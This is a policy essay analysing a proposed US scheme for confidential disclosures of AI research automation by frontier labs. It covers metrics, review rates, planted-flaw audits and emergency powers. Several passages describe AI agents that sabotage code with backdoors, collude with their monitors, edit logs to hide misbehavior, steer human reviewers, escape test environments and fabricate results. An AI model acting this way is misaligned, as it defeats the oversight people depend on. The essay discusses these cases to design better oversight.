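The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee reviewed recent filings and found AI disclosures "uneven and inconsistent", according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm describes the SEC's response to the committee's recommendations as tepid. Ervine (2025) quotes the case against new requirements, which is that existing rules already make companies tell investors how AI affects their results, risks and business, and that the SEC should "resist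 the temptation to adopt prescriptive disclosure requirements" for every new technology. That position is reasonable for an agency that protects investors, but it doesn't help a government that wants to know how fast AI research is changing.

Even researchers who want the SEC to do much more have a different goal from ARI's. Strauss and colleagues want companies to report material impacts rather than abstract capabilities. They propose a section of Form 8-K for AI incidents, a permanent section on AI in annual reports and guidance on what counts as material. Their examples of material incidents include systematic model failures, major service outages and errors that force a company to compensate or help large numbers of customers. ARI wants the government to hear about a lab whose AI has taken over most of its research, but under this plan the lab might have no incident to report if there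 had been no outage or loss.

### Who takes the investor's place?

A securities filing has many readers who can act on it. Investors can sell their shares, analysts compare one company with another, and shareholders can sue over false statements. If one analyst misses a warning, another may make money by finding it. The SEC can concentrate on whether companies disclose what they should, because investors judge whether the news is good or bad.

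Under ARI's proposal, most filings would be confidential, so the regulator would have to interpret the numbers as well as enforce the duty to file. An understaffed office could miss an important change, and nobody outside it would have the chance to notice. Where an investor might respond to a filing by selling shares, the regulator could examine the company or tighten its standards.

Secrecy also removes some of the pressure that makes public disclosure effective. Allmendinger and colleagues give two examples of this pressure. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups after an independent audit made those gaps public. Under ARI's plan, companies would publish summaries only for the safety, evaluation and oversight category, so most of the pressure to improve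 would have to come from the regulator.

On the other hand, a company can tell a regulator things it would never publish. Rivals could learn from a detailed account of which research tasks a lab had automated, so the lab's lawyers would probably keep a public filing as vague as possible. Fewer people would see a confidential filing, but it could contain much more information.

Confidentiality also answers a common complaint about quarterly reports. Critics say that quarterly reporting burdens companies and makes executives focus on short-term results. On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting public companies replace their three 10-Qs a year with a single half-yearly report (InvestmentNews, *Semi-annual reporting will bring big changes, but the fiduciary duty remains*, 2026). Ayoola (2026) wrote in April that a move away from mandatory quarterly filings could be the most significant change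 to US securities disclosure since the current system began more than 50 years ago. ARI's plan to copy the quarterly schedule may seem odd when the SEC is considering relaxing it.

The complaint about short-term thinking mostly concerns share prices, which a confidential report wouldn't directly affect. A company might still time its decisions around the reporting calendar, such as by waiting until a quarter had closed to automate a sensitive part of its research, but the material-change disclosure is meant to catch that. The burden would fall on a few companies that each spend at least $100 million a year on training. AI's role in research is also changing so quickly that longer reporting intervals would miss important changes. Two half-yearly reports could have shown Claude leading almost none of Anthropic's research in February and a quarter of it in August, without showing how its role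 grew between those dates.

Bank supervision may be a better model than securities law, because bank examiners see confidential information and can demand changes without waiting for investors to react. ARI already cites the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks as the model for the examiners it proposes, and the quarterly disclosures could give those examiners regular data to work from. Personal certification would still be worth copying from securities law, which requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each 10-Q. ARI would make each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework, but the blueprint doesn't require anyone to sign the disclosures. Requiring a personal signature would give at least one senior person a reason to check the figures.

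### What could "material" mean for research?

The simplest way to adapt the legal test would be to replace the reasonable investor with a reasonable official. A shift would be material if such an official would probably consider it important when deciding whether to examine the company, revise the safety standards or use emergency powers. This is close to what accounting specialists call impact materiality, the idea that companies should disclose risks to other people even if those risks never cost the company anything.

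The Supreme Court's test of probability and magnitude would fit this version well, because small signs can matter if they make an extreme outcome more likely. But officials may disagree about both quantities, whereas investors broadly want a good return and courts have spent decades deciding what is important to them. An official who expects research automation to cause an explosion in AI progress might consider a rise of five percentage points urgent, while a colleague who expects it to have little effect would find the same rise unremarkable, so companies would have to guess which view the regulator held.

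A numerical threshold would remove the guesswork but would be hard to choose. Suppose for simplicity that the share of research led by Claude had grown at a constant percentage rate from 1% at the end of February to 26% at the end of August. It would then have doubled about every 39 days.

- If every doubling required a filing, the first would have come in early April, when Claude led only 2% of the work. Once AI led more than half of the research, the rule would never apply again, because the share couldn't double.
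- If a filing were due whenever the share rose ten percentage points above the last quarterly figure, the first would have come around the end of July. That is only about a month before the figures for the next quarterly disclosure.

No single day in those six months would have stood out as the turning point. Form 8-K suits bankruptcies and cyberattacks because they usually have a date, but research automation may grow through thousands of small decisions to let an AI agent handle one more task.

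Regulators could deal with this by listing specific events, as the SEC does for bankruptcies. A company might have to report when it first lets AI start a large training run without human approval, when it begins to use a much more capable model in its own research, or when people stop reviewing some type of work. Officials could check whether such an event had happened without deciding how important it was. Another obvious event to list would be the first time a type of research reaches full autonomy, although companies might disagree about what counts. 吕 reports that Anthropic grades its research on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and that no work had reached the top level by August.

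Any fixed list of triggers would miss developments nobody anticipated, and companies could avoid some triggers by making a change in small steps. The SEC handles this by combining automatic triggers with ones that depend on judgment, and a regulator under ARI's proposal could do the same.

It would be harder to say when a company had discovered a gradual shift in automation than when it had discovered a cyberattack. Someone usually notices an attack, but a company learns about a shift in automation only if it measures its own research. Even then, the result can depend on the method, as METR's wide range of estimates for the speedup at Anthropic showed. An Anthropic researcher who moved the central estimate from 1.9 to 2.1 might have discovered that the company had crossed its threshold, or might just have chosen a different method. Because a company could otherwise report less by measuring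 less, the regulator would need to require measurements on a regular schedule, as well as prompt decisions about the results.

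## Can the automation of AI research be measured well enough to report?

Regular measurements would help a regulator only if they were comparable from quarter to quarter and someone outside the company could check them. AI companies can already count the compute their agents use and the share of the agents' work that people examine. It is much harder to measure how much AI speeds up research, or whether the people who review AI's work understand it.

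### Why ARI prefers figures that an auditor can check

In its August blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation ranks auditable figures, such as the compute share, above companies' own estimates of researcher-equivalent hours (the time people would have needed for the same work).

An examiner could compare a company's filing on compute with records from the software that runs its chip clusters. That software records who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect frontier companies to track compute closely anyway, because they have to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead for large training runs.

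Researcher-equivalent hours depend on an estimate of how long people would have taken to do the work that AI agents did. Suppose agents run 200 experiments overnight, and a person would have needed 400 hours to set them all up. A good researcher might have found the same answer in 20 hours with ten well-chosen experiments. The company could defend reporting either 400 hours or 20, and nobody could tell from its logs which was right.

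Auditable counts are also flawed, because they measure effort rather than progress. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) makes this criticism of several popular metrics, including the share of code that AI writes and the number of agent workdays per human workday. OpenAI's research organization reported 5.7 agent workdays per human workday in November 2026. That ratio could double because agents did twice as much useful work or took twice as long to do the same work.

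ARI's compute share has the same problem. A company that made its agents more efficient might report less automation even as it handed them more of its research. Still, an examiner can confirm the compute figure and then ask what explains it, while an estimate of hours saved is itself in doubt.

### How much faster do researchers work with AI?

People often call AI's effect on human performance "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support and doesn't specify what a study measured or how. This ambiguity is part of the reason estimates of AI's effect on research vary widely.

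Surveys are the cheapest method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's research staff put the figure at about four times. The difference may come from better models, different jobs or the staff's enthusiasm for their own product. Chan and colleagues add that people may overrate a new tool and later underrate it as their expectations rise. Once AI takes over a task completely, researchers may also stop thinking of the task as part of their job and leave the gain out of their answers.

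Self-reports can even get the direction of the effect wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

METR ran the experiment again with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more. Many participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the trial may have understated the gain. The participants in both trials were open-source programmers, so the results may not apply to researchers at frontier AI companies, who work with stronger internal models.

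Tests of the models alone also give mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but fail most complex debugging problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that benchmarks leave out some of what slows real research, such as vague goals and the long wait to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

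Even a perfect measure of researchers' speed wouldn't show how fast AI was improving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that companies need more automation just to keep up their current pace. Surveys would then show a large gain in researchers' speed while the models improved no faster than before.

Cunningham and colleagues try to connect the two by asking when progress would keep accelerating even if a company added no people or chips. Their model follows a small improvement around the loop:

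- A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching the same capability with about 1% less compute, adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score.
- The better model raises the company's effective research effort by some percentage for each point on the index. This is the hardest number to measure.
- Each extra 1% of research effort eventually yields about 1% more algorithmic efficiency. The estimate rests on historical data in which both roughly tripled every year.

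The loop sustains itself only if the original 1% produces at least another 1%. Since 0.065 × 15.4 is about 1, each point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues use the productivity gains that engineers report to estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived. That is below the threshold, but they think it has been rising. METR's first trial also gives good reason to doubt such self-reports.

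ARI's compute figures could provide a better estimate. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the missing number equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that reflects how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Existing studies put this factor between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, just over half of research spending would have to go to running AI researchers for the loop to sustain itself, while at 0.15 the loop would fall just short even if all of it did. The range is rough because it combines two studies that used different tasks and models.

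Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on AI's share of spending. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. But the share itself can't be calculated from that growth alone, because it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

Under ARI's proposal, companies would report the level every quarter. The regulator would also need to know how much of the research budget goes to compute rather than salaries, which is easy to collect but which ARI doesn't ask for. If compute is 75% of a company's research spending and agents use 20% of that compute, agents account for 15% of research spending.

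A company could learn more by randomly giving research teams different amounts of labor and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest varying the amount of AI labor instead of human labor. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would again have the problems of self-reporting, so under ARI's rules they would belong among the supplementary estimates.

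### Fourteen metrics and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026, five months before ARI released its blueprint. They recommend using several together because each can mislead on its own.

| Metric | What it tracks | How to collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research benchmarks | AI's potential to do research | Set tasks such as replicating a paper | Tasks are simpler than real research |
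| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add value | Give each group the same tasks | Expensive, and results depend on the participants' skill |
| Oversight red-teaming | Whether reviewers and monitors catch sabotage | Tell an AI to sabotage work in a test environment | Doesn't show whether AI would try this unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | AI's tendency to deceive or cheat | Put models in tempting situations | Models may notice the test and behave better |
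| Compute efficiency | Pace of AI progress | Compare the compute needed for a fixed score each year | Doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI |
| Staff surveys | Perceived productivity | Ask researchers regularly | Subjective |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | AI's influence on training runs and releases | Add a short survey to each sign-off | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' time | Shift from doing work to reviewing it | Time-tracking software | Privacy concerns, and it misses mental effort |
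| Defects in AI's work | Flaws that get past each kind of review | Label AI outputs and record later problems | Companies may define defects differently |
| Subversion incidents | AI's real attempts to undermine research | Monitor agents and log incidents | AI may avoid detection |
| Researcher headcount and performance | How much human labor remains | Personnel records | Hiring changes for many other reasons |
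| Distribution of compute | Shift toward internal use of AI | Classify jobs on the company's chips | Companies may use different categories |
| Compute's share of research spending | Shift from labor to machines | Company accounts | Chip prices and larger training runs also affect it |
| AI permission lists | What AI may do without approval | Record each team's access rules | Practice may differ from the rules |

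For confidential reports to governments, Chan and colleagues recommend four of these metrics: the distribution of compute, compute's share of spending, subversion incidents and AI's role in high-stakes decisions. ARI's blueprint covers the distribution of compute in its quarterly disclosures and at least some subversion incidents through a separate duty to report safety incidents. Its most important omission is probably AI's role in high-stakes decisions. An agent that runs thousands of routine tests uses vastly more compute than one that recommends which model to train next, so compute figures could make the routine work look far more significant.

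The paper's best idea for judging human review is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Chan and colleagues distinguish both from oversight capacity, which is how much oversight a company could provide with its staff, knowledge and tools. A company with plenty of capacity may still skip reviews to save time or money.

Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check, reducing the number of researchers and leaving the rest with less detailed knowledge of the code. It can also narrow the gap, because agents free up researchers' time for review and a company can monitor agents constantly, in ways employees would not accept. An AI that makes fewer mistakes also needs less oversight.

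A review-sampling rate measures only the oversight a company performs. Suppose company A's agents produce 10,000 outputs, one in ten of them flawed, and people review 20%. Even if reviewers catch every flaw in the outputs they review, about 800 get through. Company B's agents also produce 10,000 outputs, but only one in a thousand is flawed, and people review 2%. About ten flaws get through. If the flaws are equally serious, B has a much smaller oversight gap despite its lower review rate. To compare the companies' oversight gaps, the regulator would need the defect records from the table as well as the review rates.

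Most of these metrics also describe automation that has already happened. They could miss the most important change because, by Amdahl's law, automating the last 5% of the work might speed up research dramatically while barely changing the reported share of automated work. Headcount could even rise before that point, since people become more valuable as AI does more of the other work.

### What an invented company could report

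A hypothetical company's AI agents might use 10% of its compute in one quarter to reason and write code, and launch training experiments that use another 20%. The company could honestly report that autonomous work used 10% of its compute if it counted only the agents, or 30% if it also counted the experiments. An auditor could confirm either figure from the logs.

Both figures would help the regulator. The 10% is closer to what Cunningham and colleagues need to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. The 30% is a better guide to how much research AI directs, and would also show if a company had given a few agents control over very large experiments. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the compute that agents can allocate without human approval for much the same reason.

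Companies have more room to choose what counts as "autonomous." Suppose the company starts asking a researcher to approve each batch of experiments with a click, and the researcher never rejects one. It could relabel the experiments as supervised work and cut its reported share from 30% to 10% without changing the research. By Anthropic's August figures, the automated share of its research could be zero, 26% or over 90%, depending on which level of automation counts.

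The agents also produce 40,000 outputs in the quarter, and people check a random 5%, or 2,000. If *n* outputs are flawed, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If reviewers recognize every flaw they see, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one when about 59 outputs are flawed. If they miss half, about 119 outputs must be flawed for them to have the same chance.

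A 5% sample works quite well for ordinary mistakes. If 1% of the outputs contain a bug, about 20 of the 400 bugs will turn up in the sample, and the company can estimate its bug rate to within about half a percentage point. But if an agent has hidden a single backdoor in the training code, there is a 95% chance that nobody looks at it.

The company could reduce that risk without checking any more outputs. If it identified the 1,000 outputs that mattered most, such as changes to training code and security monitors, people could check all of them and use their other 1,000 checks on a random sample of the rest. The reported rate would still be 5%, even though people would now check every critical output. Regulators could detect this improvement by asking for separate rates for critical and routine work.

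A less scrupulous company could raise its rate by changing what counts as an output. It might group the 40,000 outputs into 4,000 packages of ten and count a package as reviewed if someone had looked at anything in it. The same random checks would then produce a rate of about 40% instead of 5%.

Chan and colleagues worry that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that AI companies also have reasons to exaggerate in public how much AI contributes to their research. A regulator could therefore check a company's reports against its public statements. A company that told investors its agents were transforming its research but reported very little autonomous work to the government would have to explain the difference.

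The main defense against relabeling is a common definition, which ARI would leave to regulators. Examiners would also need the underlying logs to recalculate the figures themselves. Definitions will have to change as research does, and a company could use a change to hide a jump in automation. Regulators could make this harder by requiring figures under both the old and new definitions for at least one quarter.

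### Does a high review rate mean that people understand the work?

ARI would also have companies report on their human review against a test of meaningful oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation's test includes four conditions:

- People can intervene in an AI system's outputs or actions before these become part of wider research, and they actually do so.
- The amount and speed of the AI's work still allow a supervisor to assess each separate action properly.
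- The supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
- The review process gives people real control over the AI's autonomous decisions.

The first condition is fairly easy to audit. Permission lists show where people can intervene, and logs show whether people approved a change before or after it took effect and how often they rejected one.

The second condition may already be impossible to meet. Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August. Even at ten seconds each, checking them all would have taken people nearly 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for more than 17,000 full-time reviewers. The condition makes more sense if an "action" is a whole experiment or a finished change to the code, but the blueprint doesn't define the term. ARI attaches no specific penalty to failing the test, so a company could admit that its reviewers can't keep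 up, which would be useful for the government to know.

The last two conditions depend on judgment. Two companies with identical practices could disagree about whether a supervisor has "sufficient" information, so the answers would be much harder to compare than compute figures.

All four conditions concern human supervisors, but AI now does most of the checking. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from company reports that less than 0.01% of agent activity at OpenAI and Anthropic reaches dedicated human safety review. This excludes everyday code review, so people look at a larger share of the work. It also isn't clear whether reading an AI's summary of an output amounts to examining the output, so the regulator would have to decide whether it counts toward the review-sampling rate.

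There is a good case for letting AI do much of this work. Suppose an AI reviewer at the invented company checks all 40,000 outputs and catches 60% of the flaws. Human reviewers catch 90% of the flaws in the outputs they check, but they check only a 5% sample, so they catch 4.5% of the total. For ordinary bugs, the AI reviewer is far better. Chan and colleagues expect that AI tools could make oversight cheaper or more effective.

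The case is weaker for deliberate sabotage. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share the blind spots of the agents they check, or even collude with them. If the reviewer is a copy of the model that hid a backdoor, it may miss the backdoor, and the human sample would be the only independent check. Companies should therefore report human and AI review separately, since a combined rate close to 100% could hide how few people were involved.

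Human review can also be superficial. In a trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, when AI agents had secret instructions to favor one option, the people working with them chose that option 86% of the time. A company could report a review rate of 100% because people approved every important decision, even if the agents decided almost everything in practice.

A review rate also doesn't show how quickly a company acts on what people find. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the whole delay, from the agent's action to the fix. They also worry about sudden surges in flags. At Anthropic's usual rate of about 50 human reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to clear, although the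 company could presumably move faster in an emergency.

The most direct way to test whether review works is to plant flaws and count how many get through. The US Transportation Security Administration does this by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays. Clinical laboratories likewise must process samples whose correct results only the testers know. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as code changes with backdoors, throughout the agents' work and measuring the share that both monitors and people miss.

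Suppose examiners planted 200 flaws at the invented company. The AI monitors flag 150, but human reviewers wrongly dismiss 15 of those. People find another 10 among the 50 that the monitors missed. That leaves 55 undetected, a miss rate of 27.5%. Unlike a review-sampling rate, the miss rate would rise if tired reviewers started approving everything.

Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has already run tests of this kind on AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could benefit if the government required more such tests. But its point about the gap in the evidence is strong, because no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

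Tests with planted flaws probably make review look better than it is, because people and AI models may both be more careful when they suspect a test. The company also has to remove every planted flaw before it can affect a real model. A company that designed its own test could choose easy-to-find flaws, so government examiners would need to choose the flaws and change them regularly.

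## Who would read the filings, and what could the government do with them?

ARI's August blueprint gives examiners the right to go into a company and see its records, which they would need in order to plant flaws in its code or even just to check its compute figures. The blueprint also covers who could read a filing, what the regulator could do about it and when the government could punish a company. The October proposal that DiMolfetta reported may differ on any of these rules.

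### Where a filing would go

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) leaves open which agency would receive the filings. The Commerce Department could do the whole job, or several agencies could share it. ARI wants the regulator to keep the filings confidential, protect them with security that matches their sensitivity, and withhold trade secrets when answering requests under the Freedom of Information Act. That law requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies.

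The most relevant FOIA exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that it protects at least information that a company normally keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. A review-sampling rate would probably qualify, but a number the company had already announced, like Anthropic's 26%, probably wouldn't. Congress could prevent arguments over each figure by writing secrecy into the statute, which another exemption allows. Lawmakers could still ask for the filings, because FOIA doesn't authorize agencies to withhold records from Congress.

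ARI limits the public summaries to safety, evaluation and oversight because it considers this information less commercially sensitive than the rest of the filings and more useful to the public. People might learn, for example, how much of a company's safety testing is done by AI, but not how much of the work on its next model is.

The government would also publish an annual report that combines data from all the companies. With so few companies, it would be hard to keep their figures anonymous. Suppose three companies file, and the average share of compute for autonomous work in the report is 30%, so the three shares add up to 90%. A company whose own share is 40% can work out that the other two add up to 50%. If one of those has told investors that its share is 20%, the third must be at 30%. The Census Bureau avoids this problem by withholding figures that would reveal too much about a single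 business. A regulator that did the same with five or six companies might be able to publish little more than ranges and general trends.

### From a filing to an examination

Nobody can check a filing from the form alone, so companies would have to keep the underlying records. If the regulator had questions about a filing, it could examine the company directly or hire an accredited private firm to do so under government authority, with secure access to those records. Incident reports and whistleblowers could also prompt an examination, and ARI wants the law to protect employees who report violations.

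ARI says there is no healthy market for such firms yet, so the government would conduct all the assurance examinations at first. But outside experts can find problems that a company has missed. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

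A private auditor that depends on a company for its income may go easy on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Once private auditors took on routine safety checks, ARI would have developers choose some of the auditors themselves. The fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and ARI would cap how much of an auditor's revenue could come from one developer. When a disclosure prompts an examination, the regulator would choose the auditor so that the company couldn't pick a lenient one.

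The records may be unreliable if AI agents can alter them. METR warned in October that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security. ARI's proposal would require companies to keep records but doesn't specify which ones, for how long or how to protect them from the agents. The regulator should at least require companies to store agents' logs where the agents can't edit them.

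The outcome of an examination would depend on the company's safety framework. Suppose a company reports that its agents' share of compute has doubled while the share of work it samples for review has fallen from 5% to 1%, and examiners then find that agents have been changing the training code without human approval.

- If the framework promised human approval for such changes, the company has broken its own commitment, and the finding would count against it when the regulator judged its compliance.
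- If the framework promised nothing of the kind, the company has complied with it. The regulator could still find that the framework falls short of the federal minimum, or require human approval in the next set of standards.

In either case, the regulator could require the company to report more, perhaps by asking for monthly figures on that kind of work. This may be the most useful response to a change that looks worrying but breaks no rule, because it would give officials better information while they decide what to do. New standards could take much longer. ARI wants the regulator to update the standards on a fixed cycle but doesn't say how long the cycle should be.

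### When could the government punish a company?

ARI tries to make honesty safer than concealment:

| What the company does | What could follow |
|---|---|
| Knowingly makes a false statement | A penalty |
| Fails to keep the required records | A penalty |
| Finds and corrects its own error in good faith | Protection from a penalty |
| Truthfully reports heavy automation or weak review | No penalty for the report alone, but possibly an examination |

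The word "alone" matters in the last case because a truthful report can still lead to an examination, which can show that the company has broken its framework. If a company's lawyers expected that, they would have a reason to describe its automation as vaguely as the rules allowed.

How well the penalties deter lying depends on their size, which ARI doesn't specify, and on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a truthful report would lead to an examination and a delay that together cost the company $50 million, and the government had a one-in-five chance of detecting a false one. A company that cared only about money would lie unless getting caught cost it more than $250 million in total. If whistleblowers and regular examinations raised the chance of detection to one in two, that threshold would fall to $100 million. Fines that would ruin most businesses might therefore do little to deter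 a leading AI company unless examiners checked filings often.

Penalizing only *knowingly* false statements protects honest companies, which will make mistakes while measurement methods are new. But a company that relabeled autonomous work as supervised could usually escape the penalty by saying it had interpreted the definition differently. The rule also gives companies little reason to check their numbers, because a company that never checked might not know they were wrong. Congress could also cover reckless statements and add a penalty, which ARI doesn't list, for filing late or not at all.

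Complying with the rules wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits under state law. A company might worry that people suing it would demand to see its confidential reports, and ARI doesn't say whether courts could order the company to hand them over.

### Could a filing help to stop a model?

The blueprint would also create an emergency power, separate from the disclosures. Senior officials in offices named by Congress could order a company to stop developing a model, stop using it internally, withdraw it from the public or take specific safety measures. The order would take effect at once and last 72 hours. If the government asked a court for an extension within that time, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or imminent, and the company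 could appeal.

A disclosure would almost never meet that test by itself. A report that agents now use 60% of a company's research compute shows that the research has changed, but not that anyone is about to get hurt. The filing would be more useful as a reason to send in examiners. ARI's proposal would require examiners to report immediately any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the federal standards nor the company's framework covers, and that finding could support an emergency order.

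Even the fastest filing may be too slow for an emergency. Suppose a company discovers on a Thursday that a new model has taken over most of its training experiments. It files the following Wednesday, the fourth business day. Examiners arrive on Thursday, and an official issues an order at noon on Friday. The government then has until noon on Monday to go to court. The order comes eight days after the discovery. At the rate Anthropic reported for August, Anthropic's agents would make about 260 million decisions in that time. ARI also wants companies to report safety incidents promptly. If a model had already escaped its controls, that report would matter far more than the material-change disclosure.

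ARI expects emergency orders to be rare because each company would already have to state in its framework when it will stop development or deployment. If a material-change disclosure showed that a company had crossed a threshold for stopping but kept going, the regulator could treat this as a breach of the framework instead of having to prove imminent harm.

ARI also says in the blueprint that a company should halt further development or deployment while the adequacy of a safety measure is in dispute, which could have a larger effect than the emergency power. ARI doesn't say who can raise a dispute or who settles it, so an examiner who doubts a company's AI reviewers might be able to stop a training run without the 72-hour limit or the court hearing that an emergency order requires. Congress would need to close that gap, or the limits on the emergency power would protect companies much less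 than they seem to.

### What the public couldn't check

In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained that the public and lawmakers had no meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do, and asked for transparent, independent evaluations. Confidential filings would inform officials, and could inform lawmakers, but the public and outside researchers would still learn little about the automation of core research. If the regulator decided that a sharp rise in automation was harmless, independent scientists could not check that decision against the same numbers.

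The White House's framework for reviewing frontier models shows how hard it can be to get information from a government that wants to keep it secret. The group Protect Democracy went to court to enforce its FOIA request for the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Within two weeks the government had produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that these revealed the framework only "very partly". A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

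ARI's plan would keep much less secret than that. Congress would debate the law in public, and the regulator would publish every company's safety framework. Only the companies' data would stay confidential. Secret rules do more damage than secret data because they favor whoever gets to see them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that had read the White House framework were large, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

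Still, ARI could make more of the data public without giving away much of commercial value. The Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. AI moves so fast that figures on how a company divided its compute might be harmless to publish after two. The regulator could also say whether a public summary leaves out anything important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could act against their developers, includes a statement of this kind. It says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can use such a statement to judge how far to trust a summary, but only if they trust the person who saw the rest.

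METR wants some researchers to have much deeper access after serious incidents. By July 2026, it had documented 44 cases of misbehavior by major developers' AI agents, such as escaping from a test environment, fabricating results or doing something the user didn't want. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases and be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

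ARI's plan has no such role for researchers. An accredited private firm might see a company's records if the regulator hired it, but a university scientist would see only the public summaries and the annual report. The plan could give researchers access by copying the Census Bureau's secure research centers, where approved researchers work with confidential business data and officials check their results for anything that would identify a company. Those checks would have to be strict because there are so few AI companies. But even a few outside researchers could challenge the regulator's interpretation of the records.

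### Theft and political misuse

Collecting reports from every leading AI company in one place would give hackers a valuable target. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the SEC, whose forms ARI adapted, and stole companies' earnings announcements before publication. Traders used them to make at least $4.1 million.

The quarterly filings would contain mostly percentages. A rival or a foreign government might learn from them where automation was working and where to invest, which could be valuable. Anthropic redacted METR's report out of the same concern. But a thief couldn't rebuild a model from figures on how a company divides its compute. More dangerous material, such as code and experiment logs, would be in the internal records, which ARI would leave with the company unless the government needed them. Examiners could reduce the risk further by reading the most sensitive records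 on the company's own computers instead of taking copies.

Each additional reader of the filings gives attackers another way to reach them. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later someone systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would save each state from building its own system, but one stolen password might then expose reports filed with many states.

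Political misuse is harder to prevent, because the people who might misuse the filings would be authorized to read them. An official could leak a damaging figure about a company that had criticized the president, or repeatedly order examinations of a company that refused to cooperate on something else. ARI itself says that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." IFP says that any new policy on research automation must avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse.

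ARI responds by tying the regulator's powers to criteria in the law. This works fairly well for emergency orders, since a court would hear the case within days. It works less well for examinations, because the blueprint doesn't say how suspicious a filing has to be to justify one, or let a company challenge the decision to examine it. The regulator could search one company's records repeatedly while accepting a rival's filings without question, and confidentiality would make this unequal treatment hard for outsiders to see. Requiring the regulator to record its reasons for each examination and show them to an inspector general would help. So would regular access for members of Congress from both parties.

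The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened agencies' independence and expertise. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to fire members of independent commissions. Congress therefore can't rely on a regulator's formal independence to keep the White House away from the filings.

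### Does the government have the people to read them?

Five companies would send only 20 quarterly filings a year, so reading them would be easy. Checking the figures would be harder, because it requires people who understand AI research and can work through a company's logs.

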